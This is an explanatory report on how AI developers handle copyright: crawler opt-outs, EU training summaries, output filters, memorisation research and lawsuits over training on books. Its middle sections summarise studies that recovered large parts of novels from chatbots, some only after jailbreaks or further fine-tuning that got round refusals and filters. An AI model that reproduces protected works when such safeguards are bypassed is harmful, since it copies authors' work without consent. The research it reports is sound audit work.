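The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta and xAI, which didn't sign the copyright chapter, have to show another way that they meet the copyright duty.

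Outside groups disagreed about whether the final text was an improvement. In *Final AI Code of Practice published*, Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, called it a gain for rightsholders because nearly all the relevant measures had gone from "best" or "reasonable" efforts to commitments. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends the public domain, pointed out that the drafters had dropped a measure aimed at memorisation in the model itself. Measure 1.4 covers only the model's outputs. A developer could therefore comply even if its model had memorised a whole novel, provided its safeguards kept the text from reaching users. Those safeguards wouldn't protect the novel if someone stole or published the weights, because the output filter wouldn't come with them.

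### Acquiring and crawling

A company can obtain a novel without visiting the author's website. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) says that part of the training data for Claude Opus 5 came from "acquired physical texts". Anthropic also used licensed material and private datasets from third parties, but it doesn't name the titles, sellers or licensors.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company "does not pursue partnerships solely for access to publicly available data". A novelist who has made three chapters freely available online should therefore expect to rely on an opt-out for those chapters rather than a licence fee.

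OpenAI says it also filters out websites that repeatedly infringe copyright, using the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as "a signal". That wording leaves OpenAI free to keep data from sites on the list. Measure 1.2 refers to the findings of European courts and authorities, which OpenAI doesn't mention in its summary, and a pirate site could be on a European list but not the American one. Anthropic signed the same measure but doesn't describe a piracy filter in its summary.

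The main control for material on the open web is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. It works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it. The companies describe their practices in different terms. Google's statements come from its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Meta's come from its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark.

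| Company | What it says about its crawlers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot is "designed to respect robots.txt instructions" and isn't designed to get around paywalls |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot respects robots.txt "where appropriate", as well as paywalls and password protection |
| Google | Its common crawlers "obey robots.txt rules when crawling automatically" |
| Meta | Its crawlers are "designed to respect standard web protocols and ethical data collection practices" |
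| Microsoft | In 2023 it told publishers it wouldn't train its generative models on pages carrying a "noarchive" tag |

Anthropic's "where appropriate" is a significant qualification, because the company doesn't explain when it would be inappropriate to obey. In its *Model training notice*, written for the general public, Anthropic says without qualification that ClaudeBot respects these signals. Meta is the hardest to hold to its statement, because it answers the template's question about which opt-outs it honours by referring readers to its developer website and adding that the page may change.

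### Where opt-outs fall short

An opt-out through robots.txt mostly protects future work. PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* explains that blocking ClaudeBot tells Anthropic to leave a site's future material out of its training data. OpenAI says the crawled data for GPT-6 Astra was collected from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. It didn't publish GPTBot's name until August 2023, so for the first ten years of that period no website owner could have known to block the crawler.

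OpenAI partly addresses this problem. It says it takes steps to apply GPTBot opt-outs to public web datasets that others collected, "where those signals are available". This could protect a site whose pages ended up in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it checks a site's current instructions or those from the day of the crawl. Anthropic's answer to the same question covers only its own crawler. The code's crawling commitments don't cover data that third parties collected independently.

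Robots.txt instructions apply only to the site that publishes them, so if a fan copies the novelist's chapters to another site, that site's instructions apply instead. A user could also paste a chapter into a chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic train on some user conversations, subject to their users' privacy choices, but the author of a pasted text has no say in those choices.

Measure 1.3 allows for opt-out signals attached to the work itself, such as metadata in an image file. The Commission began consulting in December 2025 on which opt-out protocols developers should have to honour, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). Metadata would help with copies that keep it, but retyping or converting a text can easily remove it.

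Google's position is different because many publishers depend on its search engine for readers. Its Google-Extended setting lets a site opt out of having its pages used to train the Gemini models behind the Gemini apps and Google's business platform. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* reports that the Commission is investigating whether publishers can keep their work out of the AI answers in Google Search without disappearing from its results. The code only encourages search companies to make sure that an opt-out doesn't directly harm a site's indexing. The Commission's inquiry also covers YouTube, where creators must let Google use their uploads for purposes including AI training.

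### Removing duplicates

OpenAI and Google say they remove duplicates from their training data. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Removing duplicates reduces the risk of infringing output because models are more likely to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data. A famous opening paragraph might appear on thousands of web pages, and deleting most of the copies makes the model less likely to reproduce it.

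Deduplication is a poor way to honor an opt-out because it normally leaves one copy in place. In the template, Google still lists it first among its measures for respecting reservations of rights. The companies also use deduplication to improve data quality and save computing power, so they would probably do it even without copyright law.

### Refusals, filters and complaints

Once a copyrighted work is in the training data, the remaining controls act on the model's answers. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted content, including audio, and had built filters to block music. In its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks the model to care about creators' rights while recognising that analysis, short quotation and parody are often legitimate. Such refusals depend on the model recognising that a request is for copyrighted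 material, so it may refuse to print the first chapter of a novel but continue the text when a user supplies the opening lines.

An output filter checks a model's answers for copied text without relying on the model's judgement. Microsoft offers business customers one that looks for known text, such as song lyrics, news articles and recipes. GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, can block suggestions that match public code over a stretch of about 150 characters. Google tells developers that Gemini may cut off an answer if it detects "recitation". Such filters work best on exact copies of works they have on file. They will tend to miss translations and close paraphrases, which can also infringe. A novelist who isn't famous has no way of knowing whether a filter covers her book.

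Meta can't guarantee that either control stays in place for models whose weights it has released, such as the Llama series, because users can retrain the model or leave out the filter. Its Llama licences prohibit infringing uses, which puts the responsibility on the user.

If all of this fails, the novelist can complain. Measure 1.5 requires signatories to handle complaints in a "diligent, non-arbitrary manner", but a complaint must be about a breach of the code's commitments and be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". She would need to show, for example, that a crawler ignored her instructions, but the company has the best evidence of what it collected. Removing the book from the dataset would not change a model that had already been trained on it. The developer could block her text in the output, but it would normally have to retrain the model to be sure of removing what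 the model had learned from the book.

### What the training summaries reveal

The public summary of training content is supposed to help with this lack of information. Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish one, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should help copyright holders, among others, exercise their rights.

The duty took effect for new models in August 2025, but companies were slow to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful summaries from OpenAI or Google after they launched GPT-5 and Gemini 3 that year. Google dated its Gemini 3 Pro summary 2 July 2026, about eight months after the model's release. OpenAI dated the first version of its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission could begin enforcing the duty. The timing suggests that the companies responded more to the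 prospect of fines than to the duty itself.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 follow the same template.

| Question | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Over 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video | Over 10 trillion tokens and 1 billion images; no audio or video |
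| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Licences from rightsholders | Ticks "Other" and describes "broad partnerships" | Yes, for text and images |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Most relevant domains crawled | Types only, such as research repositories and document-sharing services | Types only, plus endings such as .com and .org |
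| AI-generated data | Yes, partly from GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 | Yes, partly from its own unreleased models |

These answers help readers compare companies. A film studio learns that OpenAI used a great deal of video and that Anthropic reports none for this model. The novelist learns that Anthropic used printed texts, but she can't find out from either document whether her book or website was included.

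The companies could have told her more without publishing their datasets. Common Crawl releases dated collections, so she could have looked for her site if they had named the versions they used. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers using Common Crawl did not name the version, and that none had named the websites they crawled, although the template asks for domain names. The lab, a research group in Dublin, also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI, for example, posts its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act.

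By early December the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency* page. It gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 a C. Both got a D+ for usefulness. Pleias, a small French company that trains on openly licensed and public-domain texts, got an A+ on both measures. The template evidently allows a full answer, though a company that uses only open data risks far less by giving one. The lab also gives a preliminary list of 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none.

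### Indemnities for customers

A business that publishes a model's output could itself be sued for infringement. In 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a copyright indemnity, a promise to defend business customers against such claims and cover the resulting costs. Google's indemnity also covers claims about its training data.

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google attach conditions to the protection they offer customers against copyright claims. Microsoft requires customers to use the filters built into its products and not to try to produce infringing material. Customers who build their own applications on its Azure service have had to do more, such as instructing the model not to infringe and testing what it produces. OpenAI and Google exclude customers who switch off or ignore their filters and source citations. Meta's Llama licences instead require users to indemnify Meta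 against claims arising from their use of the model.

A developer that indemnifies its customers against copyright claims has a financial reason to prevent infringing output. But the indemnity is weak evidence that the developer's filters work. The developer might offer it because few people sue individual customers, or because it can afford to pay those who do. Since the promise is made to customers, a novelist whose work is copied gets nothing from it unless she discovers the copying, brings a claim and wins or settles.

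### Media Manager and Sora

OpenAI has twice promised rightsholders more control than robots.txt gives them. In May 2024 it announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators tell OpenAI which works they owned and whether it could train on them. OpenAI said the tool would recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources, and aimed to have it in place by 2025. The opt-out would have covered the fan's copy of the novelist's chapters, because it would have applied to the text itself rather than to a web address.

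OpenAI missed that date and doesn't appear to have released the tool since. The template for GPT-6 Astra's summary includes a question about which opt-out solutions OpenAI honours. OpenAI answered by describing robots.txt and the limits on its crawler, and didn't mention a register of works. The tool may have proved very difficult to build, since OpenAI would have had to verify who owned each work and find altered copies among trillions of words. But creators have gone more than two years without the control OpenAI told them was coming.

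OpenAI acted much faster on Sora 2, the video generator it launched on 30 September 2025. At first, studios had to ask OpenAI to exclude their characters from users' videos, and clips of famous cartoon characters spread immediately. On 3 October, Altman announced that OpenAI would give rightsholders finer control over their characters, in a system closer to an opt-in, and would try to share revenue with those who allowed their characters to be used. Users soon found that Sora was refusing requests for well-known characters, though Altman had warned that some would still get through.

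OpenAI could make that change in days because it only had to restrict what users could generate. Media Manager would have had to control what went into training, which is more expensive and much harder for outsiders to see. The new policy on characters didn't change what Sora 2 had already been trained on, and Sora 2 is one of the models for which the AI Accountability Lab has found no training summary.

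## Why claims about copyright controls are hard to verify

A novelist who blocks a developer's crawler can't tell from the outside whether it made any difference. She would need to know whether her book was in the training data, whether the developer obtained it lawfully, and whether the model can reproduce it. Researchers can test a model for copied text and look for statistical signs that the developer trained it on a particular book. But a model trained on a pirated copy behaves much like one trained on a purchased copy, so most of what the public knows about where developers got the books has come from lawsuits.

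### Was the book in the training data?

A membership test is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it learned from, so most tests measure how well the model predicts a text and flag it if the prediction is unusually good.

Suppose a tester checks 10,000 books, of which the developer used 100. The test catches half of the books the developer used and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

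- It correctly flags 50 of the 100 used books.
- It wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 unused books.
- Of the 149 flagged books, 50 were in the training data, or about a third.

If the test flagged the novelist's book, it would therefore probably be wrong, even though it wrongly flags only one unused book in a hundred. The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how many of the 10,000 books the developer used, which the novelist doesn't know. If the developer had used 5,000, the same test would flag 2,550 books and be right about 2,500 of them.

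She doesn't know that the false alarm rate is 1% either. If it were 5%, the test would wrongly flag 495 books in the original example, and only about 9% of its flags would be right. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can put a reliable limit on this rate for a commercial model. A tester would have to know how the model would respond to the book if the developer had left it out. Finding out would require training otherwise identical models without the book, but outsiders don't have the rest of the data and couldn't afford the training.

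Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing model, and each has a flaw:

- **Books published after the model's training.** The developer can't have used them, but they mention newer events and may differ in style, so the model could predict them worse for those reasons.
- **Books published just before and just after the training data ends.** These are more alike, but the comparison says nothing about older books. The developer may also have collected its books long before the official cutoff date.
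- **Unpublished drafts of the same book.** The developer can't have used these either, but publishing the final version changes what other people write.

Zhang and colleagues use Harry Potter to illustrate the last problem. Imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because its training data would have included reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about him. Comparing the two versions would therefore wrongly suggest that the developer had used the books. Cruder evidence has the same problem. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it could have learned to do that from Wikipedia.

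In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests, which try to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, often flag texts that merely resemble the training data. They warned that a developer could use this to discredit an auditor in court. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) similarly reports that the tests mostly detect wording and differences between collections of text. A developer could also paraphrase books before training on them, which would make the tests even less reliable. Membership tests may still help an investigator decide which books to ask about, but they are poor evidence that a developer used a particular book.

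### Can the model reproduce it?

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data. Researchers usually measure it by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues with the same words. A long enough match, usually at least 50 tokens (about 37 words), is also good evidence that the passage was in the training data, because the model would be extremely unlikely to produce it by chance. However, the model may have learned a famous passage from a website that quoted it rather than from the original work.

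Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so one failed attempt to extract a passage doesn't show that the model can't produce it. If the model produces the passage with probability *p* on any one try, it fails on all of *n* independent tries with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the passage at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on this formula.

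If *p*, the chance that a single attempt produces the passage, is 0.001, a tester who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of finding it, and one who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance. Most testers who stopped at 100 would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't produce the passage. Yet if a million users each gave the model the same opening once, about 1,000 of them would get it.

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 passages, and the results matched. They also showed that someone who can see the model's probabilities doesn't need to repeat the request, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance, the passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A developer can do this calculation for its own models, and anyone can do it for an open-weight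 model, but users of a commercial model often can't see the probabilities.

### Memorised books in open models

The largest of these studies, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), tested 14 models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used. The researchers moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%.

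Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, but there were exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel by this measure. When the researchers gave it the opening words, it generated nearly the whole book. It had also memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% and 6% for similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. So a developer's training choices seem to matter a great deal, and an author can infer little about one model from a result for another.

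These results are more convincing than a typical membership test because the researchers also ran the procedure where memorisation was impossible or very unlikely. They tested Llama on books published after its training, and they tested a model that Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. In these tests, the procedure flagged only passages that appear in many other places, such as copyright notices and famous quotations.

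A developer's average can also mislead. In the same study, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Meta could truthfully call memorisation rare, though that would not reassure the owners of a book the model had memorised almost entirely.

### Memorised books in commercial models

Commercial chatbots add refusals and filters to the model, so researchers might expect to extract much less text from them. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025. They tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

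| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after a jailbreak, whereas Gemini and Grok produced it without one. Even the 4% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words. However, Harry Potter was an extreme case, and most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. The researchers also used different settings for each model, so readers can't use the figures to rank the companies. All four models are now old, and the study doesn't show how well their successors' safeguards work.

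Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about the problem in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recovery figures for a large set of books, and these figures need the most caution. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books. After giving the models further training on other texts, they reported recovering as much as 85–90% of a book.

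Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes that figure. The study behind it counted any match of five or more words, far below the usual 37, and pooled matches from about 100 times as much text as the book contained. The prompts also summarised the passages the models were meant to recall, so a model could have pieced together a short match from names and phrases in the summary. Cooper says the researchers should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training to measure the score without memorisation.

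In one of the study's controls, GPT-4o received further training only on machine-written stories and still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Liu and colleagues consider the effect of that training marginal. Cooper replies that a score of that size can't be treated as almost nothing in a control and as a fifth of a book elsewhere.

A version of the paper that breaks the matches down by length supports much of this criticism. In the experiments on authors whose books weren't used in the further training, the models "covered" an average of about 49% of each book. But 77% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in passages of 50 words or more, which made up roughly 3% of the average book. There were still serious exceptions, such as *Coraline*, where passages that long covered 69% of the book for GPT-4o.

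Cooper isn't neutral, having co-written both of the other studies, which use stricter measures, but the objection about length is still valid. Cooper went public because current and prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the disputed figures in court, where a developer's experts would probably have found the same problems.

### Why a filter doesn't remove the text

When an output filter blocks a copied passage, the weights stay the same, so the model is just as likely to produce the passage next time.

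If a model reproduces a passage with a probability of 0.001, a filter that blocks 99% of copies reduces what a user sees to about one copy in 100,000 tries. A tester who tries 1,000 times then has only about a 1% chance of finding the passage. The filter is useful because far fewer copies reach the public, but the tester can't tell whether the model can no longer produce the passage or the filter is blocking it. If the company removed the filter, the passage would appear as often as before.

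Training a model to refuse has a similar limitation. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. The earlier version readily reproduced books and the later one hardly did, but the researchers recovered most of the text from the later version by training it further. They used the disputed measure, so the exact amounts are doubtful. Still, the result fits what Ahmed and colleagues saw with GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter of a book but produced more of the text under a different setup.

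In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies" of the information they learn from, and Google made a similar claim. They were right in the sense that the weights contain no text files, but a model that can recite thousands of words of a novel must hold that text in some form. Authors couldn't learn from the companies' assurances how much of a novel a model could recite.

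### Did the company obtain the book lawfully?

Testing a model can occasionally give a hint of where a text came from. Liu and colleagues searched two large web archives for the passages they had recovered from models, and about 90% of those longer than 150 words weren't there. Nearly all the books were in well-known pirate collections. This suggests that developers used complete books and not just quotations from websites, but they could have bought the books and scanned them.

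Only an AI company's records can settle where it got a book, and outsiders have obtained those records mainly through the courts. More than 100 lawsuits over generative AI and copyright were pending in the summer of 2026, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Six cases show what litigation can and can't reveal.

| Case | Latest known position | What it revealed |
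|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, US | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which a judge provisionally approved in September 2025 | Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and later bought and scanned millions of printed books |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, US | Meta won on training in June 2025, because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their market. A claim about sharing pirated files continued | Meta had taken books from pirate libraries after exploring licences |
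| *New York Times v. OpenAI*, US | The court let the main claims proceed in April 2025, and no ruling on fair use is known | The newspaper's experts could search training data under OpenAI's supervision, and the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs |
| *Concord v. Anthropic*, US | The guardrail agreement dates from January 2025, and no final ruling on training is known | Anthropic already had guardrails against reproducing song lyrics, and agreed to keep them |
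| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Germany | GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, won in November 2025. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026 | ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in response to simple requests |
| *Getty v. Stability*, UK | Getty lost its main remaining copyright claim in November 2025 and later got permission to appeal | Some of the model's images carried versions of Getty's watermark |

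*Bartz* is the clearest example of a lawsuit revealing what a company wouldn't otherwise have published. The settlement came with a searchable list of nearly half a million works, so authors could look up their own books. A book's presence on the list shows that Anthropic downloaded it, but doesn't prove that Anthropic trained a model on it. A book that isn't on the list may still have been among the seven million copies, because the settlement covered only works that met certain conditions, such as timely copyright registration.

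*Kadrey* shows how much depends on the evidence the plaintiffs happen to have. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did not show that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Such evidence may not exist for some of them. Cooper and colleagues found that every model they tested had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by his fellow plaintiff Ta-Nehisi Coates.

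That difference also makes it harder for authors to sue together. Cooper and colleagues argue that claims about memorisation are poorly suited to class actions, because each author would need separate evidence about each book and model. The *Bartz* settlement avoided this problem because it was about downloading, and one set of company records could identify all the books. A novelist who isn't famous therefore has a much better chance of joining a case about piracy than one about memorisation.

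A court can enforce the agreement in *Concord*, which makes it firmer than most of what companies promise about copyright. Anthropic must keep its guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. If the music publishers find that the guardrails aren't working, they can notify Anthropic, which has to investigate. But the agreement covers only the model's answers, and the publishers have to find failures themselves.

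Courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains a copy of the works it was trained on. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained the song lyrics in dispute, while the High Court in London found that Stability's image model, Stable Diffusion, was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. Both could be right about the facts, because the Munich case involved short texts that the chatbot readily recited, and the London case involved a different kind of model and different evidence.

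American courts had not ruled by the summer of 2026 on whether a model contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper expect them to decide that it does only if users can get the work out without much difficulty. Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented the defendants in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though he had no clients by July 2026. If the prediction is right, evidence about how often a model reproduces a work will matter even more. Such a rule would also leave developers of open-weight models more exposed to liability, since they can't rely on filters.

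### The developers' reasons for secrecy

Developers give three main reasons for not opening their data and logs to outsiders. One is trade secrecy. A developer's choice of texts, and how it cleans and mixes them, can make its models better than a rival's, and some licences may be confidential. This is a good reason not to publish the whole dataset, but a weak one for refusing a confidential search for one book, since the result would reveal almost nothing about the rest of the data.

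Privacy is a stronger objection when outsiders ask for users' conversations than when they ask to search training data. OpenAI fought the court's order to remove identifying details from the 20 million chat logs and hand them over. Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because people describe their health, families and jobs. Searching training data for a published novel doesn't normally require anyone to read private chats.

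The companies also say that copying is rare. OpenAI has called it "a rare bug", and told the court that 99.99% of the 20 million chat logs had nothing to do with the case. If the other 0.01% were relevant, that would still be 2,000 conversations. The rate across all conversations also doesn't show how often the model copies when someone asks it for a particular work. Rarity still matters for judging how much harm a model does, and developers can reasonably object to evidence that depends on thousands of attempts or a jailbreak.

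Cooper argues, about the disputed study, that nobody would use a chatbot to pirate a book, since buying one is cheaper. The study's experiments probably cost thousands of dollars and produced scattered fragments. The argument is less convincing for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a test recovered about three-quarters of Harry Potter from it for less than the price of a paperback. Pirate websites are still easier to use, so the strongest complaint against the developer may be that it copied the book for its own benefit, whether or not readers stop buying the book.

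### What would make the claims easier to check

The most direct remedy for the novelist would be to let an independent auditor search the training data. She would send in her book, and the auditor would look for long matching passages and report whether the book was in the data and where the company got it. Unlike a membership test, this doesn't require guessing how the model would have behaved without the book. The inspections in the *New York Times* case show that a developer can let outsiders search its data without giving them a copy.

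The auditor would still have to know that the company had provided all of its data, including collections it had since deleted. Someone would also have to pay for the searches, and no authority seems ready to take on the job. Under a recital of the EU AI Act, the AI Office is to monitor whether developers meet their copyright duties, without assessing their training data work by work.

Authors could also plant marker texts, which work without the company's cooperation as long as the tester can measure how well the model predicts them. The novelist would pick one string at random from, say, a million possible strings and hide it in the code of her web page. After the company releases its next model, she would check how well it predicts her string compared with the others. If the model wasn't trained on the page, her string is no more likely than any other to rank highly, so it has a 1% chance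 of being among the 10,000 best predicted.

This gives her a limit on false alarms that an ordinary membership test lacks. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as sound if she chooses the string at random and it doesn't influence anything else online. Getty's watermarks unintentionally provided similar evidence, since an image generator is unlikely to invent another company's logo.

Markers can't help with books already in circulation, a developer may strip them out when it cleans the data, and a model may not learn a string that it sees only once. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports good results for several kinds of marker, but these come from 36,000 simulated trials, not tests on commercial models. In one simulated setup, a positive result was 73 times as likely when the developer had used the text as when it hadn't. But if the developer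 had used only one in 100 of the texts tested, a positive result would be right only about 42% of the time (73 ÷ (73 + 99)). An author could make a positive result more reliable by planting several markers and setting a stricter threshold for one.

Signed data records would be most useful for checking whether a developer acquired its data lawfully. When the developer obtained a file, it would record the source, date, licence and hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered. It would then sign the record and deposit it with a third party. Years later, an auditor could recalculate the hashes and confirm that nobody had changed the files or their records.

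A signature can't show that a company's records are complete or true. The company could train on a pirated collection and leave it out of the records, so auditors would also need to compare the records with what went into each training run. The records would still make concealment riskier, because a developer that used a pirate library would have to name it as the source or leave out files that an employee or a court might later find.

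Developers could also tell authors how much of their books a model has memorised. The study of open models used 394 days of computing on a single graphics chip to run over 3,000 experiments, or about three hours each. The largest commercial models would need more computing, but a company could afford to run the test for authors who asked. The company would need to test the model without its filter as well as the finished product, and let an outsider repeat some of the measurements. The novelist would then learn whether the model could recite her chapters and whether only the filter was stopping it.
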